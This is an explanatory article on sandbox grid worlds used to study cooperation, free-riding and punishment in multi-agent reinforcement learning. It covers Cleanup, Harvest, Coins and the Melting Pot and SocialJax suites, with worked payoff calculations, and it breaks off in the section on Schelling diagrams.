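# Sandbox worlds for observing emergent moral behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning

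## What a sandbox world is and the ideas needed to read one

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a sandbox world is a small simulated environment where several artificial agents interact and learn by trial and error. It is typically a flat grid a couple of dozen squares across with a handful of agents. Researchers write its rules so that private gain conflicts with the common good, then watch whether the agents share, free-ride, punish or plunder. The field took shape around 2017, much of it at the AI laboratory DeepMind, and its questions come from game theory, economics and the psychology of cooperation.

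Cleanup is one of the standard sandbox worlds. Five agents start on a map with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. The river already holds so much waste that no apples can grow. An agent earns one point for each apple it eats and nothing for cleaning, and it has to leave the orchard to clean the river. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes an episode in which one agent, the leader, goes to the river every so often and begins to clear waste. Several others join it, and there are apples for everyone until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. But the researchers had given these followers extra reward for matching how much the leader's conduct helped others. When they filled the world with only copies of the leader and let those copies keep learning, the cleaning quickly fell away.

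*Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, describes three other possible outcomes. All the agents may eat until the apples run out and then all go to clean, which is equal but wasteful. A few may specialize in cleaning while the rest eat, which saves walking but leaves the cleaners worse off. Or the agents may alternate on staggered schedules, which keeps most of the equality of the first outcome and most of the efficiency of the second.

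The experimenter programs a simulator and a learning procedure, but none of these patterns. The division of labor, or the failure to find one, emerges from the two together. The experimenter can therefore make apples scarcer, shorten the agents' memory or add a punishment, then rerun the simulation from the start and see what changes. Hertz and colleagues hope to learn which features of a setting, and of the minds in it, produce the kind of cooperation that people achieve, and to draw predictions that researchers can test on human players in a laboratory.

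### Reward, policy and learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step the agent receives an observation (in Cleanup, a window of 15 by 15 squares around itself), takes one action from a short list such as "step forward" or "turn left", and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability based on the observation. A neural network stores the policy. The network starts out random, so the agent acts randomly at first. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

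"More reward" has to be measured over some time horizon, which discounting sets. The agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), which gave the field its central definition, sets γ to 0.99 by default. An apple 100 steps away then counts for about 0.37 of an apple now, and one 500 steps away for less than 0.01.

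Their agents used a method called Q-learning. For every observation s and action a, the network holds an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward to come. After each step, in which the agent receives reward r and finds itself in a new situation s′, the estimate shifts:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Suppose the estimate for "step forward" is 2, the step yields an apple, and the best action from the new position has an estimate of 3. The experience then gives a target value of 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from 2 to about 2.2. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes acts at random to keep discovering things. Later studies often use other algorithms, but the logic is similar, and it suggests why Cleanup is hard. Eating an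 apple brings an immediate reward, while cleaning only helps apples grow later, and other agents may well eat them. The agent has to learn the link between cleaning and later rewards from noisy experience.

Most of these experiments use independent learners. Each agent runs its own learning algorithm on its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. The practical reason, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. In a version of Cleanup with nine actions, five agents have 9⁵ = 59,049 possible joint actions at every step.

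The drawback is that the reward an agent gets from a policy can change as the other agents change their behavior. Staying in the orchard may be an excellent policy while two other agents clean. If those two return to the apples, the same policy earns nothing, even though the world's rules have not changed. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) adds that the effect is stronger when agents know less about one another's policies.

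Independent learners also ignore how their own moves affect what a partner learns, which a thoughtful player would consider. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) illustrates this with a game in which one player, Row, always does better in a given round by playing Down. If she keeps playing Down, her partner settles on a reply that gives her 2 and him 1. If she keeps playing Up instead, he learns a different reply that gives her 3 and him 2. An independent learner might stumble into this second pattern, but it cannot aim for it because it does not model its partner as learning.

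### The dilemma in a single move

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the classic social dilemma, each player makes only one choice. Two suspects in separate cells can each stay silent or testify against the other. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both testify, each serves two. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three. Each suspect serves less time by testifying, whatever the other does, yet both serve less time if they both stay silent than if they both testify.

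Game theorists write such a situation as a matrix game, a table of what each player receives for each combination of choices. With two players who either cooperate or defect, there are four payoffs. R is the reward to each when both cooperate, and P the punishment to each when both defect. When only one cooperates, the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff, and the defector receives T, the temptation. Leibo and colleagues call the game a social dilemma when it meets four conditions:

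1. R > P: mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation is better than being the one who cooperates with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation is better than taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, the first two conditions hold because R exceeds both P and S. The third holds because 2R = 6 exceeds T + S = 4. If T were 7, two players who took turns defecting against each other would average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating. Both halves of the fourth condition hold because defecting gives a player 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A player who considers only its own payoff therefore defects in either case, and two such players get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by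 cooperating.

Greed and fear can also occur separately, as they do in two other standard games that Leibo and colleagues use:

| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |

"Greed" and "fear" here refer only to differences between payoffs. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organizations, states that the terms do not refer to thoughts or feelings. They have the same limited meaning when applied to a neural network that maximizes T.

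### Why one move is too thin

Hertz and colleagues list several advantages of matrix games: they state a dilemma concisely, every laboratory understands them the same way, and theory often supplies an exact solution to compare behavior with. According to Leibo and colleagues, these games lack most of what makes a dilemma hard in practice. Real dilemmas extend over time, so "cooperate" describes a whole course of behavior rather than a single action, such as a step to the left. Cooperation also comes in degrees, since one can clean a lot, a little, or only when someone is nearby. The parties don't choose at the same instant, and each can see what the other is starting to do, though each sees only part of the world.

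Hertz and colleagues show how to reduce Cleanup to a two-by-two table with the choices Clean and Eat. But the table leaves out staggered schedules and arrangements in which each agent tends its own stretch of river.

Leibo and colleagues concede that realism alone is a weak argument for the richer model, since the simpler one would be preferable if both led to the same conclusions. Their case rests on an experiment in which the conclusions differed. They built two worlds. In Gathering, two agents compete for apples and can use a beam to knock each other out of play for a while. In Wolfpack, two hunters earn more by catching prey together. Both worlds have settings whose payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a matrix model would treat them alike. But when they gave the agents larger neural networks, the agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack.

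Their explanation is that extra network capacity helps agents learn whichever behavior is harder. Hitting a moving rival with a beam is harder to learn than picking apples, while hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone. The results show that the outcome also depends on how hard each behavior is to learn, which the payoff table leaves out. Two small worlds and two network sizes are too few to establish that cleverer agents are kinder or crueler in general.

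### Markov games and sequential social dilemmas

The richer model is a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. It consists of:

- a set of states, each a complete description of the world at one moment (in Cleanup, where every agent, apple and patch of waste is);
- an observation function, which fixes how much of the state each player sees;
- a set of actions for each player;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and everyone's actions together;
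- a reward function for each player.

When the players follow policies π from a starting state s₀, player i can expect the discounted payoff

$$V_i^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i,2} + \cdots\,\big]$$

where the second subscript of each reward r counts the steps, and 𝔼 stands for the average over all the ways chance could run. A Markov game with one state is a matrix game, played once or repeatedly. A Markov game with one player is the ordinary setting of single-agent reinforcement learning.

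Leibo and colleagues define a dilemma in a Markov game using the same four payoffs, but with whole policies in place of single moves. They take a cooperating policy and a defecting policy and find the players' long-run payoffs for each pairing. These are R when both players follow the cooperating policy, P when both follow the defecting one, and S and T when one player follows each. A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game together with two separate sets of policies, one cooperating and one defecting, such that these payoffs satisfy the four conditions above from at least some states.

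Cooperation comes in degrees, so the researcher sorts policies into the two sets by choosing a measurable behavior, α(π) (unrelated to the learning rate), and two thresholds. In Gathering, the behavior is aggressiveness, meaning how often an agent fires its beam relative to the time both agents are in play. Policies with α(π) below a threshold α_c count as cooperating, and those above a threshold α_d count as defecting. With thresholds of, say, 5 and 20 shots per hundred steps, a policy that fires 3 times counts as cooperating, one that fires 40 times as defecting, and one that fires 10 times as neither.

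Under this definition, whether a world is a dilemma depends partly on which behavior researchers count and where they set the thresholds, so someone who counted a different behavior could reach a different conclusion about the same map.

Cleanup has five players, too many for a two-by-two table. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, therefore restated the conditions for any number N. Write C(k) for what a cooperator earns on average when k of the others cooperate, and D(k) for what a defector earns in the same company (their own indexing differs slightly). The conditions become:

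1. C(N − 1) > D(0): everyone cooperating is better than everyone defecting.
2. C(N − 1) > C(0): cooperating among cooperators is better than cooperating alone.
3. D(k) > C(k) when k is small (fear), or when k is large (greed), or both.

With two players, these conditions reduce to R > P, R > S, and either P > S or T > R. A Schelling diagram, which plots C and D against k, is the standard way to check that a world poses a real dilemma. The old third condition, 2R > T + S, has no counterpart here. Its absence may be an advantage, because Eccles and colleagues observe that in Cleanup the group does best when some agents clean while others eat.

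Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal when defecting is always the best policy over a short enough horizon. Cleanup and Harvest both qualify. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and never grow back on a patch that the agents have stripped.

### Providing and holding back

Cleanup and Harvest represent two kinds of dilemma. Cleanup is a public goods problem, in which someone must make a sacrifice to provide a benefit open to all, and agents defect by free-riding. Harvest is a common-pool resource problem, in which each user depletes a shared stock that exists from the start, and agents defect by taking too much. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) distinguishes the two by who makes the sacrifice. In Cleanup, the cleaners make it and everyone benefits, while in Harvest every agent faces the same temptation.

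An agent that always stands still shows restraint in Harvest, but in Cleanup it contributes nothing, and no apples would ever grow if every agent did the same. Cooperative behavior in one world is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave in the other. Cooperation in Harvest can also be perfectly equal, with every agent holding back a little, whereas agents in Cleanup must either divide the labor unevenly or learn to take turns.

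### What the experiments describe

An engineer who puts agents in such a world usually wants to know which learning method is best, but Leibo and colleagues ask "what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule?" Their aim is descriptive, so if the agents ruin the orchard, that is a finding about the rule and the world, not a fault to repair. The moving target, a nuisance to the engineer, is part of what they study, since people also have to learn while others around them are learning.

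Shoham and colleagues use "description" to mean the study of how natural agents, chiefly people, learn, and they insist that such work must justify its choice of learning rule. Leibo and colleagues partly justify theirs by noting that signals resembling those in their algorithm occur in the brain, and that this family of algorithms is a candidate theory of how animals form habits. They therefore limit their claim to whatever part of cooperation arises from habit rather than deliberation. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, an account of the same work for the public, goes further and likens the trained agents to "homo economicus", the rational actor of economics. That comparison seems poor, because an agent that never reasons about its partners' learning falls well short of rational foresight.

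The agents are also flawed as models of people, who quite often cooperate in these dilemmas. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) still starts from the premise that independent learners fail to cooperate unless someone adds a term to their objective. Hertz and colleagues attribute this failure to the assumption that agents are purely self-interested. Modelers have to relax that assumption, for example by adding social preferences, before the agents cooperate as people do. Hertz and colleagues also list as a mismatch that an agent starts as a random network, while a person starts with a brain shaped by evolution and a lifetime of experience. The safe reading is that the experiments describe learning rules, and that any resemblance to human groups needs separate evidence.

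A pretrained agent, a large language model that acts in an environment, is not a blank slate either. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed eight such models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in worlds that extend Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. At every step a harness, the software between model and world, sends the model a prompt explaining the game, along with a description of its surroundings, a record of its experience and its own notes. The model replies with one action and at most one change to the notes. The notes and records carry what it learns from one trial to the next, and rewards do not adjust the network.

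The difference in origin changes what an observer can infer. When an agent trained from scratch cleans the river, the explanation must lie in the world, the reward and the learning procedure, because nothing else has shaped its behavior. A language model was first trained on a lot of human writing, including plenty about shared resources and selfish neighbors, and its developers then trained it further. If it starts cleaning the river on the first day, the cause might be that writing, the later training or the wording of the prompt.

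For either kind of agent, "moral" is at this stage only a label for conduct that helps or harms others. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster reimplementation of many of these worlds, also counts the river tiles that agents clean in Cleanup and the apples left on the map in Harvest, because an agent's earnings do not fully capture its behavior. A cleaned tile counts the same whether the agent was responding to a penalty for earning more than its neighbors, had run out of apples to eat, or chose the cleaning action at random.

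## Choosing a world: Gathering, Wolfpack, Harvest, Cleanup and their successors

Researchers can observe only the acts that their chosen world allows. For example, they can't study overharvesting in Wolfpack or the shirking of a shared chore in Coins. The worlds below share a flat grid, a window of view that moves with the agent, a handful of movement actions plus one or two beams, and episodes that usually last 1,000 steps. They differ mainly in how one agent can harm another and how long the harm takes to appear.

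### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues built Gathering for two players. Each sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and has eight actions: moving in four directions, turning left or right, firing a beam and standing still. Eating an apple earns 1 point, and the apple reappears a fixed number of time steps later. A player hit twice by the beam leaves the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no points in itself, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

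In Gathering, researchers can adjust how long apples take to return, which sets how scarce food is. They can also adjust how long a removed player stays out of the game, which sets how much a player can lose in a fight. Gathering therefore suits studies of whether scarcity breeds conflict. It is poorly suited to studying conservation, because apples return on a timer however many the players take. Cooperation in Gathering also amounts to not shooting, so an agent that has not learned to aim would count as cooperative.

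Wolfpack has the same view and actions, but the two players are wolves chasing prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, called the capture radius, receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. In the cover story, a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers. Experimenters can vary the capture radius and the size of the bonus for hunting together. The worst a wolf can do to its partner is to hunt alone. The world suits questions about coordination, such as whether an agent that has found the prey will wait for the other to catch up.

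### Harvest

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the world that later papers call Harvest or Commons Harvest. The paper adapted it from laboratory experiments in which people steered figures around a shared orchard on a screen. Twelve agents collect apples worth 1 point each. The chance that a new apple grows on an empty square depends on how many apples are within two squares of it. If there are none, nothing grows there until the next episode. Agents can also fire a beam, 20 squares long and 5 wide, that removes anyone it hits for 25 steps.

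An agent can thus harm one other agent immediately with the beam, or it can eat from a patch and harm everyone who might have used it later, including agents that never saw it happen. Harvest is the standard world for questions about restraint because of this second kind of harm.

Melting Pot, DeepMind's suite of more than 50 multi-agent worlds, includes a version of Harvest. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) gives its regrowth rule. At each step, an empty square grows an apple with probability 0.025 if three or more apples are nearby, 0.005 if two are, 0.001 if one is, and 0 if none are. An isolated two-by-two patch, where each square is within reach of the other three, shows how much harm eating one apple does.

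When the patch has all four apples, it produces nothing because there is no empty square. The first agent to eat one gains a point without any loss to the group. The empty square has three neighbors and refills after 40 steps on average. If the group always left three apples alone and ate the fourth whenever it appeared, it would collect about 25 apples in 1,000 steps.

If an agent takes a second apple before the first has grown back, it gains another point but leaves two squares empty. Each has a 0.005 chance of refilling per step, so the patch grows a new apple only about once in 100 steps. If everyone then waits until there are three apples again before harvesting, the expected harvest over the next 1,000 steps drops to 22.5. Taking a third apple leaves three empty squares with only one neighboring apple. The next apple then takes an average of 333 steps to grow, and the one after it takes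 about 100 more, so the expected harvest drops below 15. Taking the fourth apple permanently stops regrowth in the patch.

| Apples left standing | Average wait for a new one | Expected harvest over the next 1,000 steps | What the last bite cost the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 steps | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 steps | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 333 steps | 14.8 | 7.7 |
| 0 | forever | 0 | 14.8 |

Every bite pays the eater the same single point, while the cost to the group climbs from nothing to nearly 15 apples. (These figures leave out whatever is still standing when the episode ends.)

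The eater also loses part of the later harvest. If seven agents share that harvest equally, the agent that takes the second bite gains 1 point and loses 2.5 ÷ 7, or about 0.36. The bite is worth taking even if everyone else holds back, so the motive is greed as the payoff conditions define it. The agent that takes the last bite also gains 1 point but loses 14.8 ÷ 7, or about 2.1, so it would leave the apple if it could count on the others to do the same. If it expects someone else to take the apple, it will lose the later harvest either way and does better to take the point itself, so the motive is fear. The motive for overharvesting can therefore change from greed to fear as a single patch empties.

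Agapiou and colleagues observe that an agent alone in the orchard has no incentive to take the last apple of a patch, except near the end of the episode. This assumes that the agent values later apples as much as immediate ones. With the common discount factor of 0.99, a steady flow of 0.025 apples per step is worth about 2.5 points now, less than the three standing apples would bring if eaten at once, so a lone agent would strip this patch. Waiting is more worthwhile in larger patches, because many squares can refill at the top rate together. But a bare patch is not by itself evidence of selfishness, since an impatient agent could strip it while alone.

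### Cleanup

The version of Cleanup that Hughes and colleagues introduced has five players and two beams, one that removes waste from the river and one that fines another player. At each step a new piece of waste appears with probability 0.5, until waste covers 40% of the river. The chance of a new apple falls linearly as waste builds up, reaching zero at 40% coverage. If the agents keep waste below that level, about 500 new pieces appear over 1,000 steps, so the river needs cleaning throughout.

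Agents in Cleanup do most of their harm by failing to clean the river. An agent that stays in the orchard takes nothing directly from others, and its absence from the river is a problem only if too few others go. This makes Cleanup useful for studying free-riding and how a group divides unrewarded work.

In Cleanup, apples grow faster when the river is cleaner, but three main descriptions of it state this rule backwards. Hughes and colleagues give the probability of apple growth as 0.125x, where x is how saturated the river is with waste. Agapiou and colleagues write that apples grow at a rate "inversely related to the cleanliness" of the river. The formula Guo and colleagues print for SocialJax, with the two thresholds as they label them, also yields more apples from a dirtier river. The surrounding text in each case makes the intended rule clear, so these are writing errors, but the code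 is a safer guide than the papers for anyone rebuilding Cleanup.

### Coins

Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich introduced Coins in 2017. Two players share a room where coins appear at random, half of them in each player's color. A player gains 1 point for collecting any coin, but the partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's color.

Suppose 100 coins appear, 50 of each color, and the players are equally quick. If each collects only its own color, both finish with 50 points. If both grab everything, each collects 25 coins of each color and gains 50 points, but loses 50 for the coins its partner takes, and finishes with 0. If only one grabs everything, it gets all 50 of its own coins and half of its partner's, for 75 points, and the partner finishes with −25. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 75, R = 50, P = 0 and S = −25.

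The harm is immediate, and with only two players, the victim can tell who did it. This makes Coins good for studying reciprocity, meaning whether an agent returns good treatment for good and bad for bad. In the Melting Pot version, an episode runs for at least 300 steps and then ends at random, so the agents have no known last step on which to cheat without risking retaliation. Because Coins has no bystanders, researchers can't use it to study how a group treats an offender.

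### Melting Pot worlds with other moral content

In Melting Pot, a "substrate" is the map, objects, rules and rewards of a world, without its inhabitants. In most substrates, an agent sees an 11-by-11 window that reaches nine squares ahead, one behind and five to each side. Researchers can use several of the substrates to study questions that the older worlds don't cover.

Allelopathic Harvest is about conventions. Sixteen players share 348 berry plants in three colors, and can replant any unripe berry in another color. Berries ripen faster when more plants share their color, with a chance of ripening per step of 0.000005 times the number of plants of that color. Half the players get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for green.

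The plants start evenly split, with 116 of each color. With that split, the map ripens about 400 berries in a 2,000-step episode, compared with about 1,200 if all 348 plants were the same color. If players shared the berries equally and planting took no time, a player would earn about 34 points on the mixed map, 76 on a map entirely in the color it likes less, and 151 on a map entirely in its favorite. Even players who don't get their favorite color are better off with a convention than without one, but each side has good reason to hold out for its own color. Planting also takes time, and any player can leave it to the others. Players can punish each other with a beam. A first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark, and a second hit within 50 steps takes 10 points from the target and removes it from play for another 25 steps. A player takes on the color it last planted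 until it eats, so others can often see who has been planting what.

*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) adapts this world to study discrimination. One group prefers red and the other blue, and half of each group can move only every second turn, which the paper treats as something like a disability. Researchers can then check whether the slower agents end up with less.

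In Externality Mushrooms, a mushroom's color determines who gains or loses when a player eats it. A red mushroom gives its eater 1 point. A green one gives 2, split among all five players, so the eater gets 0.4. A blue one gives 3, split among everyone except the eater, who is frozen for 10 steps. Eating a blue mushroom is about as close to a pure gift as any action in these worlds. An orange one takes 0.1 points from its eater and destroys each red mushroom with probability 0.25. Red mushrooms regrow poorly, so a group that eats only those runs out of food. Agapiou and colleagues point out that each act affects the other players immediately, which makes this a sequential social dilemma but not an intertemporal one. If agents that fail in Cleanup do well here, Cleanup's delayed effects are a likely reason for their failure.

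Gift Refinements copies the Trust Game from behavioral economics, in which one player sends money that triples on the way and hopes to get some back. An agent that finds a token can eat it for 1 point or give it away, and a token given away becomes three for the recipient. The recipient doesn't have to return anything, but if it gives one of the three back, that one also triples, leaving the first agent with three tokens and the recipient with two.

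In Hidden Agenda, a game about deception, four crewmates collect gems while one impostor, whose identity they don't know, tries to freeze them. Every 200 steps, or as soon as the impostor fires its beam in front of a witness, all five go to a voting room. They have 25 steps to vote someone out, and each sees how the others are voting. The crew wins by delivering 32 gems or voting out the impostor, and the impostor wins once only one crewmate remains active. *Hidden Agenda* (2022), the paper that introduced the game, stresses that players have to piece together information from unreliable sources, and they do so without natural language. An impostor can therefore mislead only by how it moves and votes. Because the rules assign it that role, lying low is like bluffing in poker. An impostor's success shows that it can conceal, but is little evidence of whether it would deceive anyone where the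 game did not call for it.

### One name, several worlds

Papers that report results "in Harvest" may be describing quite different situations. For each regrowth rule, the last column below gives the average wait before a second apple grows in the four-square patch from earlier, starting with a single surviving apple.

| Version of Harvest | Players | What the beam does | Regrowth chance beside 1, 2 and 3 apples | Wait from one apple to two |
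|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | 12 | removes the target for 25 steps | 0.01, 0.01, 0.05 | 33 steps |
| Hughes and colleagues | 5 | fines the target 50 points and the user 1 | 0.005, 0.02, 0.05 | 67 steps |
| Agapiou and colleagues | 7 | removes the target for a time | 0.001, 0.005, 0.025 | 333 steps |

What the beam does to its target makes the largest difference to any moral reading. In the human experiments behind Harvest, a participant could pay a fee to lower someone else's score. Perolat and colleagues replaced this fine with a time-out, arguing that a penalty is more realistic if it acts inside the game and not just on the scores. Hughes and colleagues went back to a fine. An agent that eats an apple every five steps loses five points to a 25-step removal, whereas the fine takes 50. Removing an agent also reduces harvesting, which lets the orchard recover and leaves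 more apples for the agent that fired. A fined agent stays where it is and can keep eating. Frequent firing may therefore protect the orchard in one version and take apples from neighbors in another, and a count of shots would not distinguish the two.

Cleanup changed in a similar way. The Melting Pot version has seven players, and its beam removes the target for 50 steps instead of fining it. The reported amount of cleaning the river needs can differ even between versions with the same number of players. Agapiou and colleagues state that apples grow fastest when two players clean at once, while Guo and colleagues report that apples need at least three cooperators in their SocialJax version, which also has seven players. Part of that difference may come from how much Guo and colleagues' trained cooperators clean rather than from the rules.

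The number of players can change the dilemma itself. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes the first release of Melting Pot, which put 16 players in the open orchard, compared with seven in the second release. In the patch example, each player's equal share of the loss from taking the last apple is about 3 points with five players, 2.1 with seven and 0.9 with 16. With 16, a player gains by taking the last apple even if everyone else would have left it, so greed is enough to motivate taking it, without fear of what others will do. The regrowth rule can also change the dilemma. Under either of the older rules, three standing apples yield 0.05 per step, worth about 5 points at a discount factor of 0.99, so a patient lone owner would keep the patch it would have stripped under Melting Pot's rule.

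Walls affect who benefits when an agent harvests with restraint. Perolat and colleagues drew several maps with the same apples but different barriers: regions with one entrance, regions with three, and no walls at all. Melting Pot has an Open map, a Closed one where a single agent can guard a room, and a Partnership one where guarding a room takes two. Agapiou and colleagues note that a guarded room turns the shared problem into a set of single-agent problems. An agent that harvests carefully in a room it guards is looking after its own property, whereas on the open map its restraint benefits whoever comes next.

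Other worlds also differ between versions with the same name. The original Allelopathic Harvest, in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020), had 24 players, five colors and 685 plants. In Melting Pot, eating an orange mushroom could be a small sacrifice to remove the temptation of the red ones, but in SocialJax it takes 0.2 points from every player and has no such benefit. The first Melting Pot release also has a world that embeds a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4. SocialJax's version sets S to −1 and T to 5, which doubles both greed (T − R) and fear (P − S).

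For these reasons, averaging returns or punishment rates across papers makes no sense, nor does ranking two learning methods that ran in different versions. The versions differ in their incentives, and averaging doesn't cancel those differences as it would random noise. A fair comparison runs both methods in one version and reports the player count, beam, map and regrowth rule. Results from different versions are still useful side by side. Sustaining the orchard under both a fine and a time-out, with both five and 16 players, is better evidence for a method than success in a single version.

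### Software and speed

Researchers who don't want to write their own simulator have three main options. Melting Pot, which runs on DeepMind's grid-world platform Lab2D, offers by far the widest choice of worlds. It also includes trained agents for testing how new agents behave with unfamiliar partners. Agents see the world as a color image of 88 by 88 pixels. The worlds are public, but according to Guo and colleagues, the code for the agents in DeepMind's own reports is not. A 2019 open-source project by Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues covers only Cleanup and Harvest. Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo worked on both this project and the 2018 study, so it is a natural starting point for following up that research.

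SocialJax is the fast option. It reimplements nine worlds in JAX, a programming library that can run thousands of copies of a simulation in parallel on a graphics processor. Guo and colleagues measured steps per second with agents acting at random, on one machine with an Nvidia A100 processor and 14 CPU cores:

| World | One original copy | One SocialJax copy | 4,096 SocialJax copies |
|---|---|---|---|
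| Coins | 12,000 | 2,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Harvest (Open) | 3,700 | 1,200 | 790,000 |
| Cleanup | 2,700 | 1,100 | 610,000 |

A single SocialJax copy runs slower than the original, so the whole speed gain comes from running many copies at once. For Cleanup, the gain is about 226-fold. Each agent in DeepMind's Melting Pot experiments trained for a billion steps, which would take about 103 hours to simulate in one original copy of Cleanup and 27 minutes in SocialJax. This comparison somewhat overstates SocialJax's advantage, because a laboratory with hundreds of CPUs could run hundreds of originals side by side, though few university groups have that many.

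Training takes longer than simulation alone because the networks also have to learn. For a billion steps of Coins, Guo and colleagues report under 3 hours with SocialJax, against about 150 and 1,300 hours with two standard training libraries on Melting Pot. For Cleanup, they report a speedup of 50 to 140 times. They extrapolated the Melting Pot times from measured speeds instead of running the training to the end. The reported simulation speed for Cleanup with 20 agents, 1.3 million steps per second, looks odd because it is twice the speed with seven. The speeds are best read as orders of magnitude, but the advantage is still large enough to make it practical to repeat an experiment with many random seeds or to sweep across beam strengths and player counts.

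SocialJax differs from Melting Pot in its map layouts and, as with the mushrooms, in some of its rules. Its agents receive an 11-by-11 grid of numbers, with one code for each kind of object, so they don't have to learn to recognize an apple from pixels. This simplification probably loses little, because academic entrants in a 2023 Melting Pot contest shrank each square to a single pixel anyway. Guo and colleagues advise against comparing their scores directly with those in *Melting Pot 2.0*.

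### Matching questions to worlds

| Question | World | Behavior to count |
|---|---|---|
| Does scarcity lead to aggression? | Gathering | beam shots while both agents are in play |
| Will agents join forces when working alone is easier? | Wolfpack | wolves present at each capture |
| Will agents spare a shared stock? | Harvest, open map | apples left standing |
| Will agents claim and defend territory? | Harvest, walled maps | who eats in which room |
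| Who does unpaid work for the group? | Cleanup | waste removed by each agent |
| Do agents repay good and bad treatment? | Coins | coins taken in the partner's color, before and after a provocation |
| Can agents with different tastes agree on a convention? | Allelopathic Harvest | share of plants in the leading color |
| Will agents give when the benefit to others is immediate? | Externality Mushrooms | blue mushrooms eaten |
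| Will agents trust others to return a favor? | Gift Refinements | tokens given and returned |
| Can agents hide a hostile aim, or detect one? | Hidden Agenda | votes for and against the impostor |

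## Checking that the world poses a real dilemma

Agents trained in Harvest often strip the orchard, and agents trained in Cleanup often leave the river dirty. These outcomes alone don't show that selfish behavior earned the agents more reward. The agents may have failed to learn a behavior that would have earned each of them more, in which case they faced a hard learning problem rather than a dilemma.

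The payoff inequalities determine whether a world poses a real dilemma, but these worlds have too many states for anyone to calculate the payoffs of cooperating and defecting policies by hand. Researchers therefore train policies of both kinds and measure their payoffs when they interact. Game theorists call this empirical game-theoretic analysis.

### Two players: the empirical payoff matrix

Leibo and colleagues checked Gathering and Wolfpack as follows:

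1. Train agents in settings that bring out opposite behavior. In Gathering, agents that trained with plentiful apples and short removals seldom fired, and served as cooperators. Agents that trained with scarce apples and long removals fired often, and served as defectors. In Wolfpack, the cooperators came from settings with a large capture radius and team bonus, and the defectors from settings with small ones.
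2. Choose the setting to test. Draw a cooperator and a defector for each of the two players, and play the resulting pairings for an episode each.
3. Enter the rewards in a two-by-two table and repeat with new draws until the averages settle. The averages are estimates of R, P, S and T, and the table is called an empirical payoff matrix.
4. Test the inequalities.

They repeated this across many settings of each world. Some settings of Gathering posed no dilemma, and most of those that did were Prisoner's Dilemmas. In those, greed comes from the chance to remove a rival and take all the apples. Fear arises because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does. Wolfpack yielded all three classic games (Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt), as well as some settings with no dilemma.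 A researcher who changes the team bonus may therefore also change the kind of dilemma, and has to repeat the check.

The payoff matrix depends on the policies used to build it. Gathering's cooperators had trained where resources were plentiful and had little practice at fighting. A peaceful agent that could shoot back when attacked might earn more against a defector, which would raise S and reduce fear.

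### Many players: the Schelling diagram

A full payoff table for five players with two policies each has 2⁵ = 32 cells. If the players are interchangeable, only the number of cooperators matters, so the researcher needs just the two curves of a Schelling diagram.

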